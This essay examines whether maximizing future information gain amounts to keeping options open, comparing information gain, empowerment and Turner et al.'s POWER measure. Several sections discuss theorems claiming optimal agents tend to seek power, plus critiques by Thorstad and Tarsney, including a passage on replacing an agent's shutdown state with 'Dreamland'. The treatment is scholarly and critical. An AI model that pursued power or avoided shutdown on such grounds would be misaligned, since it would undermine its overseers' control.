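# Whether maximizing future learning amounts to keeping options open

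## Information gain, future learnability and ways of measuring options

People, animals and computer programs often choose an action for what they expect to learn from it. Statisticians have worked since the 1950s on how to pick the most informative experiment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where computer programs learn to act by trial and error, have designed agents whose only reward is learning. Related research studies agents that keep their options open, meaning that they prefer situations from which they can reach many different futures. The two aims often lead to the same behavior. An agent that aims to keep learning has reason to stay in working order, keep its instruments and avoid dead ends, and so does an agent that aims to have many options. This overlap raises the question of whether maximizing future learning amounts to keeping options open.

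A researcher with a single rock sample can seal it in a cabinet or grind it up to measure its composition. She would learn a good deal by grinding it but destroy the rock, whereas sealing it would keep every future analysis possible but teach her nothing. NASA (2024) wrote a conservation plan for a similar problem after its OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back 121.6 grams of material from the asteroid Bennu. The plan aims to balance present research against the long-term preservation of pristine samples, and NASA will preserve at least 70% of the material for further research, including research by future generations. A fixed share is a sensible rule for a space agency, but it does not settle what an agent trying to learn as much as possible would do. That depends on how much can be learned from an analysis, how much could still be learned from the preserved rock, and what it means to have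 options.

### Information gain

Call the thing the agent wants to know Θ. The agent's belief b assigns a probability to each value that Θ might have, and the entropy of the belief measures how uncertain it is:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

The unit is the bit. A belief that splits evenly between two possibilities has an entropy of one bit, an even split among eight has three bits, and certainty has zero. An action a produces an observation O, after which the agent revises b by Bayes' rule to a new belief b′. Information gain is the drop in entropy that the agent expects before it acts:

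I(Θ; O | a, b) = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

The expectation E averages over the observations the action might produce, weighted by their probability under the agent's present belief. This quantity is the mutual information between Θ and O. Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a measure of the information an experiment provides, and *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still uses it to score candidate experiments.

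Suppose a coin is equally likely to be an ordinary coin or a weighted one that always lands heads. The agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about which it is, then flips it once. With probability 1/4 the coin lands tails, which proves it ordinary and leaves zero bits of uncertainty. With probability 3/4 it lands heads, which shifts the odds to two to one in favor of the weighted coin and leaves 0.918 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the flip has an information gain of 0.311 bits. The expected gain is never negative, but a particular result can leave the agent less certain than it was. If the agent had started out 80% sure that the coin was ordinary, heads would have raised its uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.92 bits.

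Unpredictability alone yields no information gain under this definition. If the agent already knows that the coin is ordinary, the next flip is maximally unpredictable but has zero information gain, because neither outcome would change the agent's belief about Θ. Similarly, an agent that maximizes the mutual information above has no reason to keep watching random static once it knows that it is static. The "noisy TV" problem, in which static holds a learner's attention, instead affects agents that seek surprise, meaning observations to which they had given a low probability. Papers do not always make this distinction. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), for example, describes the problem as a classic failure of systems that seek information gain.

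*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes knowledge-seeking agents, which are idealized agents whose only utility is learning which environment they are in. One version uses the drop in entropy as its utility. Two others use the improbability of what they observe, and they behave like knowledge seekers only in environments without noise.

### From one experiment to a campaign

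A score for single experiments is not enough for the researcher with the rock, since grinding it changes what she can do next. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, deal with this by splitting the agent's situation in two. A belief state records what the agent knows about Θ, and a physical state records whatever else bears on later experiments, such as where the instrument stands or how much of the sample remains. Write s for the physical state, b for the belief and T for the horizon, the number of future steps the agent takes into account. Future learnability is then

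L_T(s, b) = max over a of [ I(Θ; O | a, b) + E L_(T−1)(s′, b′) ], with L_0 = 0

The physical state determines which actions are available and what the agent can learn from them. The most the agent can expect to learn in T steps is the gain from the next experiment plus the learnability, over the remaining steps, of the situation that experiment leaves it in, when the experiment is chosen to maximize this total. The calculation runs backwards from the final time step to the present. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, built an agent of this type for a simulated foraging task. They set the value at the final time step to zero because no further information can arrive.

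As an example of the recursion, suppose the coin is on a table and a scanner that can detect the hidden weight is in the next room. A flip at the table gains 0.311 bits. Carrying the coin next door takes one step, and a scan there settles the question, gaining the full bit. With one step left, the agent should flip, so L_1 = 0.311. With two steps left, two flips yield 0.311 + 0.238 = 0.549 bits, whereas walking and then scanning yields 0 + 1 = 1 bit. So L_2 = 1, and the best first move is to carry the coin next door, even though that step gains no information.

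A one-step learner, which picks the experiment with the highest immediate information gain and ignores later ones, never leaves the table. As long as heads keep coming up, another flip gives some information, while the walk gives none. A campaign learner maximizes total information gain over its whole horizon, so it walks. Setting the weight on future gains to zero turns Barendregt and colleagues' campaign learner into a one-step learner. Shen and Huan point out that the campaign learner's expected total is never lower than the one-step learner's. This is because the one-step learner's policy is among those that the campaign learner compares.

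The difference matters more in some cases than in others. Ten flips of the coin would yield 0.994 bits on average, so over ten steps the one-step learner loses almost nothing. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of the field, also says that the one-step approach is easy to implement and suits situations where nobody knows how many experiments there will be. The one-step learner's loss is lasting when an early experiment makes a later one impossible.

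The sum in the recursion would mean little if two experiments could both take credit for the same piece of knowledge. They cannot. Write b₀, b₁ and so on for the agent's successive beliefs. The drops in entropy add up to

[H(b₀) − H(b₁)] + [H(b₁) − H(b₂)] + … + [H(b_(T−1)) − H(b_T)] = H(b₀) − H(b_T)

because every intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In expectation, the right-hand side is the information that the whole record of observations carries about Θ. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) proves that this also holds when the agent chooses each experiment in the light of earlier results. Shen and Huan put the same fact in terms of pay. An agent that receives a reward after each experiment for what it has just learned, and an agent that receives one reward at the end for everything it has learned,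 expect the same total under any given policy.

Other ways of rewarding changes in belief lack this property and can make an agent prefer to learn less. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of an agent that faces four unknown bits. The agent can either learn all four at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the total change in probabilities, Σ|b′ − b| summed over the steps, the first option scores 1.875 and the second scores 3, so the agent prefers the second.

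Because the gains add up to a difference in entropy, future learnability L_T(s, b) can never exceed H(b), the agent's current uncertainty about Θ. An agent that already knows Θ therefore has zero future learnability in every physical state, however many options it has.

### Three measures of options

The simplest measure of options is the number of states the agent can reach within n steps. This count overstates the agent's options when the agent cannot control which state it reaches. For example, if a lamp comes on or stays off at random whichever of two buttons the agent presses, the count is two even though the agent's choice has no effect on the lamp.

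Empowerment corrects for this. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, present it as a measure of the options "available and visible to the organism". It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations:

Emp(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is an action, or a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the actions. Empowerment is zero in front of the random lamp. In a deterministic world, each action sequence has a single outcome, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can reach. On an open floor of square tiles, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still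 can reach 61 tiles in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. From a corner it can reach 21 tiles, which gives about 4.4 bits. An agent without any perceptible influence has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

The maximum in the formula depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish potential empowerment, which is a property of a situation, from effective empowerment, which measures how much control a particular set of behaviors exerts. They also let the agent react to what it sees as it acts, so a state is empowering when many distinct skills can start from it.

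Information gain and empowerment are easy to confuse because both are mutual information, measured in bits. Information gain relates an unknown fact to an observation, while empowerment relates the agent's own action to an observation. The influence of observations on later actions is called plasticity. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) compares the two formulas and shows that information gain rewards reducing uncertainty whether or not the answer helps the agent achieve anything, and that empowerment can be high even when the agent's model of the world lacks a relation it needs for a particular goal. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment was never meant for exploration. They write that having high empowerment while knowing little about the environment is "perfectly satisfactory for the empowerment model".

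Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure options by what an agent could achieve with them. Their quantity, POWER, is based on the best value that an agent could attain from a state, averaged over many goals that it might have. Each goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total reward attainable from s when every step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a distribution D over reward functions,

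POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where the expectation is over reward functions drawn from D. The subtraction removes the reward of the present state, over which the agent has no control. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step and so keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can permanently settle in the better of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k places to settle, the value is k/(k + 1), so each extra option adds less POWER than the one before. Going from 100 such places to 200 adds about 0.005 to POWER but a full bit to empowerment. POWER also depends on the choice of D. If the only goal in D is to stay in the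 dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

Empowerment and POWER can also rank the same two states differently. In an example from an appendix by Turner and colleagues, the agent passes through a black state and later arrives at a red one. Starting from s₄, it can choose the black and red states independently, but starting from s₃, its choice of black state limits which red states it can reach. Empowerment is the same at s₃ and s₄ for every number of steps. POWER is higher at s₄ when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, because from s₄ the agent can reach both the best black state and the best red state.

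In a version with two black and two red states, where the agent stays in the red state it reaches, empowerment is one bit from either starting point, whether one looks one step ahead or ten. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before and γ = 1/2, POWER is 0.667 from s₄ and 0.617 from s₃. The measures differ because empowerment depends only on the observation at the end of the n steps, while POWER depends on the whole path. Turner and colleagues grant that one could instead apply empowerment to entire trajectories.

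The path matters for a learner because experiments happen along it, which suggests that POWER is more closely related to future learnability. But POWER averages over rewards that depend only on the state, while the reward for learning also depends on what the agent already knows. The scanner provides one bit of information on the first visit and none on the second. This limits how directly theorems about POWER apply to agents whose goal is to learn.

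### What "amounts to" can mean

The phrase "amounts to" covers three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that the two aims are identical, meaning they rank all actions alike. Viteri and colleagues refute this with a counterexample. A machine has an alarm that is equally likely to ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display. Playing reveals nothing about the alarm but leaves the display responsive to the buttons.

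Inspection gains one bit at once, so an agent that maximizes information gain over any finite horizon inspects. An agent that maximizes its average empowerment never does, because the live display gives it one bit of influence at every other step and a dead display gives it none. The two choices differ in information gain only if the horizon is finite or later gains are discounted. Otherwise both yield the same two bits in the end, because a playing agent eventually hears any alarm that rings. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) treat knowledge seeking and empowerment as alternative objectives that can be given to the same agent without changing how it forms its beliefs.

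A weaker claim is that the two aims usually lead to the same action. This is vague until someone specifies which environments count and how often "usually" is. *Active Inference* (2026) offers some support. Its agent minimizes free energy, which falls as the agent's beliefs become more accurate, and its empowerment rises as it explores, although empowerment is not its objective. But the study measures subjective empowerment, which is calculated from the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do. This measure can rise as the agent learns, even if its actual options stay the same.

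The remaining claim, that one aim is a means to the other, holds in both directions. Keeping options open helps an agent learn when an intact body, a preserved sample or access to a scanner makes further experiments possible. Learning gives an agent options when it has to find out what its actions do before it can use them. For example, an agent might have two buttons that light a red lamp and a green lamp, with a hidden switch deciding which button lights which lamp. If the agent gives even odds to the switch's two positions, its empowerment, calculated from its own beliefs, is zero, because either button is equally likely to light either lamp. One bit of information about the switch raises its empowerment to one bit. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing the state of the world never lowers empowerment on average.

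Turner and colleagues make a parallel point about POWER, using the example of an agent that can end up in any of five places, two of which are very hard to find. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it knows nothing and acts at random, because it can expect only an average reward. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it can find three of the places and choose the best, and to 5/6 when full knowledge lets it choose the best of all five. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* makes the same connection, arguing that learning about causes and gaining empowerment are closely related.

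If options are a means to learning, their value depends on the experiments they still allow. The researcher then has reason to keep her rock in the cabinet while a better instrument may arrive in time for her to use it, and to grind the rock once there is no later experiment to save it for. A researcher who valued options for their own sake would keep the rock even then.

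## When more options mean more to learn

The two aims agree when one state offers every experiment that another state offers, and perhaps some more. Call a plan a rule that fixes the agent's next action after every series of observations it might make. Write Π_T(s) for the set of T-step plans that the agent can carry out from state s, and G(π, b) for the total information gain it expects from plan π when its belief is b. Future learnability is the gain from the best plan:

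L_T(s, b) = max over π in Π_T(s) of G(π, b)

Now suppose that the agent can carry out from s every plan that it could carry out from s′, and that a plan produces the same observations with the same probabilities from either state, whatever the true value of Θ. In symbols, Π_T(s′) ⊆ Π_T(s). The best plan from s′ is then also one of the plans from s, so the best plan from s gains at least as much:

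L_T(s, b) ≥ L_T(s′, b)

The comparison requires the agent to have the same belief and the same horizon in both situations. An agent that already knows the answer learns nothing from a better laboratory. If reaching the laboratory takes a step, the agent has only T − 1 steps left, which may be too few for a plan it could have finished where it was.

The argument depends on which plans are available, not how many. Adding a hundred doors to empty rooms gives the agent a hundred more plans but no more information. A second scanner also adds nothing if the first already answers the question. An agent with only one question, about one coin, is therefore better off in a room with a single scanner than in a large building with a thousand seats and no scanner.

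The guarantee also holds only for an agent that finds the best plan. In the earlier example, the coin is on the table and the scanner is next door. With two steps remaining and walking as the only possible action, even a one-step learner walks and scans, and gains one bit. If it can also flip the coin, it stays at the table and gains only 0.549 bits, so the extra option makes it learn less.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose goals are unknown. It describes an agent's options as the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one situation offers all the lotteries of another and at least one more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is strictly more likely to choose the first. The result is strict because the extra lottery is useful for some of the goals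 that might be drawn. But a learner has one particular goal, and the extra lottery may be useless for it.

Tarsney also defines a stronger kind of power, which widens the agent's lotteries in every direction, as more money or energy might. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would choose it. A learner can choose how much to find out, but it cannot have this kind of power over its own beliefs, because a Bayesian agent's future belief must on average equal its present one (E[b′] = b). If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin is weighted, no experiment can make it expect to end up 90% sure that it is.

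### Better experiments and free information

Exact inclusion is rare because, as Tarsney notes, in most choices each action closes off something that another leaves open. But the inclusion argument also works under a weaker condition, because one experiment can substitute for another.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) discusses a way to rank experiments without fixing what they are for. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if every risk, or expected loss from acting on the result, attainable with B is also attainable with A, whatever the risk function. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the matching condition on the experiments themselves. A is sufficient for B if someone who has seen only A's result can use a random process that does not depend on the unknown to generate a result with the same probabilities as B. B is then called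 a garbling of A.

For example, someone who knows the result of the scan can imitate a flip of the coin on the table. She reports heads if the scan found a weight, and otherwise tosses an ordinary coin of her own and reports how it lands. Her reports have the same probabilities as a real flip, so the scan is at least as informative as the flip for every purpose. Garbling never increases mutual information, so the inequality for future learnability still holds if each plan available from s′ is a garbling of some plan available from s. A room with only a scanner therefore has higher future learnability than a room with only one flip (1 bit versus 0.311 bits), even though each room offers a single experiment and the two experiments are different.

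Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. For example, if the unknown consists of two independent bits, one test reveals the first bit and another reveals the second, neither test is a garbling of the other. Information gain ranks them, but the ranking depends on the agent's belief. An agent that knows neither bit gains one bit of information from either test, while an agent that already knows the first bit gains nothing from the first test.

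I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Suppose an agent can choose among acts A₁ to Aₙ now, or first learn which of the results e₁, e₂, … is true and then choose. Its expected utilities satisfy

Σ P(e_k) × max over j of EU(A_j | e_k) ≥ max over j of EU(A_j)

On the left side, the agent can pick a different act for each result, while on the right side it must pick one act for all of them. Tarsney treats this as a case of inclusion. An agent that learns the result can still take the act it would have taken anyway, so it keeps its old strategies and gains those that respond to the result.

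Good's theorem concerns how useful information is for a decision, which is not the same as information gain. Suppose the agent wins a prize for guessing correctly whether the coin is weighted. If it starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, it wins half the time without a flip and 3/4 of the time with one. If it starts out 80% sure that the coin is ordinary, it wins 80% of the time either way, because it would guess "ordinary" even after seeing heads. The flip still has an information gain of 0.17 bits, so an agent that values learning has a reason to flip the coin even though doing so doesn't improve its chance of winning.

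The theorem also assumes that looking has no drawback and does not change what the available acts would achieve. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls its general conclusion false and examines these assumptions. Wheeler, who traces the argument back to Frank Ramsey, reports the usual Bayesian reply that learning has a hidden drawback in the apparent exceptions. For a campaign learner, one such drawback is the loss of later experiments. Grinding the rock produces a result but also rules out some plans.

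### Why setting a variable can teach more than watching it

An agent that can act on the world can run experiments that no amount of watching can replace. Suppose two dials, X and Y, each show 0 or 1 and always agree. Either X controls Y or Y controls X, with equal probability, and the controlling dial shows each value half the time. Under both hypotheses the agent sees 00 half the time and 11 half the time, so watching yields zero information gain about which dial is in control, however many readings the agent takes.

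An agent that can set X to 1 can find out which dial controls the other. If X controls Y, then Y will show 1. If Y controls X, the agent has overridden that connection, so Y will still show 0 half the time. The calculation is the same as for the coin, with agreement between the dials in place of heads, so the information gain from the first setting is again 0.311 bits. Further settings add more. Being able to set a dial matters here because the two hypotheses predict different results.

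Setting a variable can show what it influences, but it also hides what normally influences it. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) explains that randomizing a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. If the dials might also be unconnected, setting X cannot distinguish "Y controls X" from "no connection", since Y doesn't respond to X in either case. Watching the dials without setting them shows whether they are connected, because unconnected dials would sometimes disagree. An agent can identify all three possibilities if it can both set X and watch, but not if it can do only one.

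Eberhardt and colleagues prove that log₂N + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough to find the whole causal graph of N variables, which shows which variables directly influence which. In the worst case, that many are necessary. Each experiment may randomize any number of variables at once. If each may randomize only one, the worst case for more than two variables takes N − 1 experiments. For 64 variables, the worst case therefore takes 7 experiments with unlimited randomization and 63 with one variable randomized at a time. The proof assumes no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and enough data from each experiment to show every statistical dependence.

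The saving comes from testing many pairs at once. If the agent randomizes one variable of a pair and watches the other, it tests whether the first influences the second. If it watches both, it tests whether they are connected at all, and if it randomizes both, it learns nothing about that pair. With eight variables, the agent can randomize variables 1 to 4, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7, and finally none. Each of the first three experiments runs 16 directional tests. Randomizing all eight variables would run none, even though it is the most thorough intervention available.

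The option to randomize several variables at once therefore matters most to an agent with little time. With eight variables, an agent that has this option is sure to find the full graph in four experiments, while one that can randomize only a single variable at a time is sure to find it in seven. Some graphs can be learned without any intervention. Eberhardt and colleagues note that if two unconnected variables both influence a third, passive data can reveal the directions of influence, because the two become dependent among cases where the third has the same value.

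### What "most reward functions" means

The inclusion argument requires one state to offer all the plans that another offers, but Turner and colleagues prove theorems that require only that the plans resemble each other. They describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of a second set if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first.

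Their proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, where the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. If the agent can reach the states beyond these actions only by taking one of them now, then at every discount factor a is optimal for at least as many reward functions as a′, under their definition of "as many". If the agent also cannot return to its starting state after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most reward distributions.

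Here "most" refers to a count of rearrangements. If you list every function that results from shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many functions on the list strictly favor a as strictly favor a′. The count does not measure how likely any of these functions is to be an actual agent's goal. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some functions are more likely than others.

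Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. A one-time reward makes no difference to an average over infinitely many steps, so only the pattern of states an agent eventually settles into matters. The theorem compares sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the agent's remaining options, then the best long-run pattern lies in the larger set for most reward functions.

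Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to three. Once it chooses a path, it cannot change sides, but on the right it can move between the rooms. If a single reward lies in one of the four rooms, the agent should go right in three of the four possible cases. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

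*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the count to many decision procedures besides optimal ones. The result applies when swapping parts of an agent's goal can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. If every goal that leads to the smaller set has n suitable swaps, at least n times as many goals lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. At the fork, n is 3, because swapping the left room's reward with that of any of the three rooms on the right redirects the agent.

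This works only if the algorithm is competent. Turner and Tadepalli observe that DQN, a standard learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Changing which items in the game it is rewarded for therefore can't redirect it to the rooms beyond, however many there are.

### Do the theorems cover information gain?

In a variant of the example, a note with a 4-bit code replaces the reward at the fork. The sixteen possible codes are equally likely, and the agent's goal is to learn which one is on the note. It reads whatever is in a room when it visits.

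If the agent knows the note is in the left room, it goes left and gains four bits. It would gain nothing by going right, even though there are more rooms there, so the number of options does not affect its choice. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes this objection to using the theorems in arguments about dangerous AI. He calls facts about shuffled values "motivationally inert" because an agent maximizes the values it has, not rearrangements of them. He adds that a decent person is not likely to act badly just because many bad actions are possible.

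An observer can still use the count. Someone who knows that the agent is a learner, but not which room holds the note, should expect it to go right with probability 3/4. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies directly to information gain here, with the note's placement as the part of the goal that changes, because there are three placements on the right for every one on the left. But swapping a placement on the left for one on the right must change nothing else. If the rooms on the right were dark, or the agent ran out of time before reaching them, moving the note there would not make the agent go right.

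The theorems are harder to apply when information gain is treated as an ordinary reward, because in the theorems a state's reward is the same on every visit. If the room with the note gave a reward of 4 each time, the agent would go there and stay forever, but a learner gains nothing there after its first visit. An agent with a finite question can gain only a limited total, so its average gain over an unlimited future is zero whichever way it goes. Theorem 6.13 therefore gives it no reason to prefer either side.

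Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that shrink as the agent visits more of the same kind of state. If F(A) is the value of having visited the set of states A, their condition is

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B) whenever A ⊆ B

so a new state v adds at least as much to a short record of visits as to a longer one that includes it. A value that counts each state only once meets this condition. They list mutual information among the examples, and it does have the property when the observations are independent of one another given Θ.

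When they are not, two observations can together give more information than the sum of what each gives alone. Suppose one room on the right holds the code encrypted with a random four-bit key, and another room holds the key. Seeing either room alone gives zero bits of information about the code, and seeing both gives four. No fixed reward per room can represent this. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, a 2026 survey, describes a method for planning with rewards of either kind by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems.

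Rewards become ordinary again if the state includes the agent's record of past visits or its belief. But Prajapat and colleagues warn that including all past visits makes the number of states grow exponentially. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the best plan. A real learner may therefore fail to benefit from extra options even when the best plan would use them.

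The enlarged state also changes the meaning of "most reward functions". With a finite horizon and finitely many observations, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, so the theorems can apply formally. But the shuffling now moves rewards between beliefs as well as between places. One rearrangement would give a reward of four bits for standing in an empty room without having learned anything. Very few of the shuffled functions reward learning about any question, so a result about most of them is weak evidence about the one that rewards learning about the code. Turner and Tadepalli say that they do not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

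The majority can disappear if goals are described differently. Suppose a goal can assign any value to any complete record of actions and observations. In a deterministic world where an agent presses one of two buttons ten times, there are 1,024 possible records whether or not the buttons work, because the record includes the presses themselves. Shuffling values among the records therefore favors neither working buttons nor broken ones. A learner would still prefer working buttons if it could use them to find something out, but that preference comes from what it is trying to learn rather than from the number of possible records.

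### When the agent does not know where to look

The number of rooms matters to the agent once it is uncertain where the note is. Suppose it thinks the note is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms. The left room then offers an expected 1/4 × 4 = 1 bit of the code, and so does each room on the right that the agent has time to visit.

| What the agent believes about the note | Visits it has time for | Expected bits of code, left | Expected bits of code, right |
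|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It is in the left room | 1 or more | 4 | 0 |
| It is in a known room on the right | 1 or more | 0 | 4 |
| All four rooms are equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four rooms are equally likely | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All four rooms are equally likely | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the agent has time to visit only one room, it has no reason to prefer the right-hand side, even though that side has three times as many rooms. The extra rooms help only if the agent has time to use them. Counting what the agent learns about the note's location doesn't favor either side, because finding one room empty is equally informative on both.

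More generally, let p be the agent's probability that the note is on the left, with the rest divided evenly among the three rooms on the right, and let m be the number of visits it can make, up to three. Left offers 4p bits of the code and right offers 4m(1 − p)/3, so the agent should go left when

p > m/(m + 3)

The threshold is 1/4 for one visit and 1/2 for three. A longer horizon makes the larger side more attractive, but a sufficiently confident belief always outweighs this effect.

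Thorstad's objection about inert rearrangements no longer applies to this agent. The agent believes that each placement is possible, so each contributes to the gain it expects, whereas before the placements were alternative goals it might have had.

Thorstad's other objection to counting states remains relevant. He imagines replacing the single state of being shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Perhaps agents would go there, in which case there is an easy way to keep them harmless. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally, in which case the number of states is not good evidence of what agents would do.

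Information gain favors the second answer. If the left room were divided into ten identical cubicles, all with a view of the wall where a note on the left would hang, there would be ten places on the left and three on the right, but the expected gains in the table would not change. Extra states increase future learnability only if they let the agent make an observation that bears on its question and that it could not otherwise make in time. A count of states or outcomes ignores this condition, so adding cubicles can inflate it.

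A better measure of options would not remove the difficulty if it had to work for all goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Consider a version of his example with four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the result is drawn at random from the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid one terrible outcome and is content with any other prefers the first situation, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants one particular outcome and is indifferent among the others prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

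Future learnability ranks every pair of states for an agent with a known question, belief and horizon, because the ranking is tied to one goal. For the same reason, it will sometimes disagree with any ranking of options that ignores what the agent wants to know.

### Worlds in which the agent can always go back

The fork matters because the doors lock. In a reversible world, where the agent can reach every state again from every other, a wrong turn costs only time. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for POWER. If an agent can go from s to s′ and back in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their proposition 5.5 states that

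|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ 1 − γ

With a discount factor of 0.99, neighboring states differ in POWER by at most 0.01, and states k steps apart differ by at most 0.01k.

Future learnability behaves similarly. Suppose the agent can walk from s to s′ in k steps. One of its plans at s is to walk to s′ and then follow the best plan for the time that remains, so

L_T(s, b) ≥ L_(T−k)(s′, b)

Starting at s instead of s′ therefore reduces what the agent can learn by at most the amount the last k steps of a T-step campaign would have added at s′. The same holds in the other direction. As the horizon T grows, L_T can only rise, but for a finite question it cannot exceed H(b), so the amount that k extra steps add shrinks toward zero. In the coin example, an agent at the table can learn 0.689 bits less than one next to the scanner when one step is left, and the same amount when two are left.

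Maximizing POWER and maximizing future learning thus agree in a reversible world with ample time, but mainly because nearly every state is about as good as its neighbors on both measures. Neither aim gives the agent a strong reason to prefer one state over another. The agreement does not extend to empowerment over a fixed number of steps. On the open floor of square tiles, an agent in the middle has about 1.5 bits more five-step empowerment than one in the corner, no matter how much time it has left. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore leaves the corner, but a learner with plenty of time stays if the thing it wants to read is there.

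## How controlling a signal reduces what it can teach

An agent that maximizes empowerment benefits from being able to control what its sensors register, but using that control can reduce what a learner finds out. Someone indoors can learn how cold the night is from a thermometer outside the window. If she brings it inside and sets the heating to 20 degrees, it will show 20 degrees, so she controls the reading but can no longer use it to learn the temperature outside.

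### A budget that control and learning share

Suppose an agent takes an action A, receives an observation O and wants to learn about Θ. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(A; O) + I(Θ; O | A) = I(A, Θ; O) ≤ H(O)

I(A; O) measures the agent's control, meaning how much its choice of action influences the observation. Empowerment is the most control the agent could achieve through its choice of actions. I(Θ; O | A) measures how much the agent learns about Θ from the observation, given its own action. The sum of I(A; O) and I(Θ; O | A) cannot exceed the entropy of the observation, because nothing can provide more information about an observation than there is uncertainty about it.

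The chain rule always holds, but I(Θ; O | A) is the agent's whole information gain only if A is independent of Θ. A is independent of Θ when the agent chooses its own actions, because it chooses using only what it already knows and so learns nothing more about Θ from its choice.

The part of the entropy that is neither control nor learning is noise, the uncertainty about O that would remain for someone who knew both A and Θ:

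H(O) = I(A; O) + I(Θ; O | A) + H(O | A, Θ)

For example, suppose a light copies the position of a lever with probability c and otherwise shows Θ, an unknown bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent sets the lever to 0 or 1 with equal probability. It sees the light but not whether the light copied the lever.

| Probability c that the light copies the lever | Control, in bits | Learning, in bits | Noise, in bits |
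|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The light has one bit of entropy in every row. When c is 0.5, the light disagrees with the lever a quarter of the time, and each disagreement proves that the light is showing Θ. The probabilities are the same as for the coin that might be weighted, so the agent learns 0.311 bits from one pull and, if it keeps the lever in the same position, 0.994 bits from ten. Partial control slows learning but doesn't prevent it. When c is 1, the agent learns nothing however often it pulls.

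An agent can also use a one-bit signal for learning at one step and for control at the next. In the earlier example of two lamps, two buttons and a hidden switch, the agent can't control which lamp its first press lights, but the result reveals the switch's position, so it learns one bit. On the second press it can light whichever lamp it chooses, so it has one bit of control and learns nothing. More generally, an agent that doesn't know what its actions do finds out by trying to exert control, but once it knows, exerting the same control teaches it nothing more.

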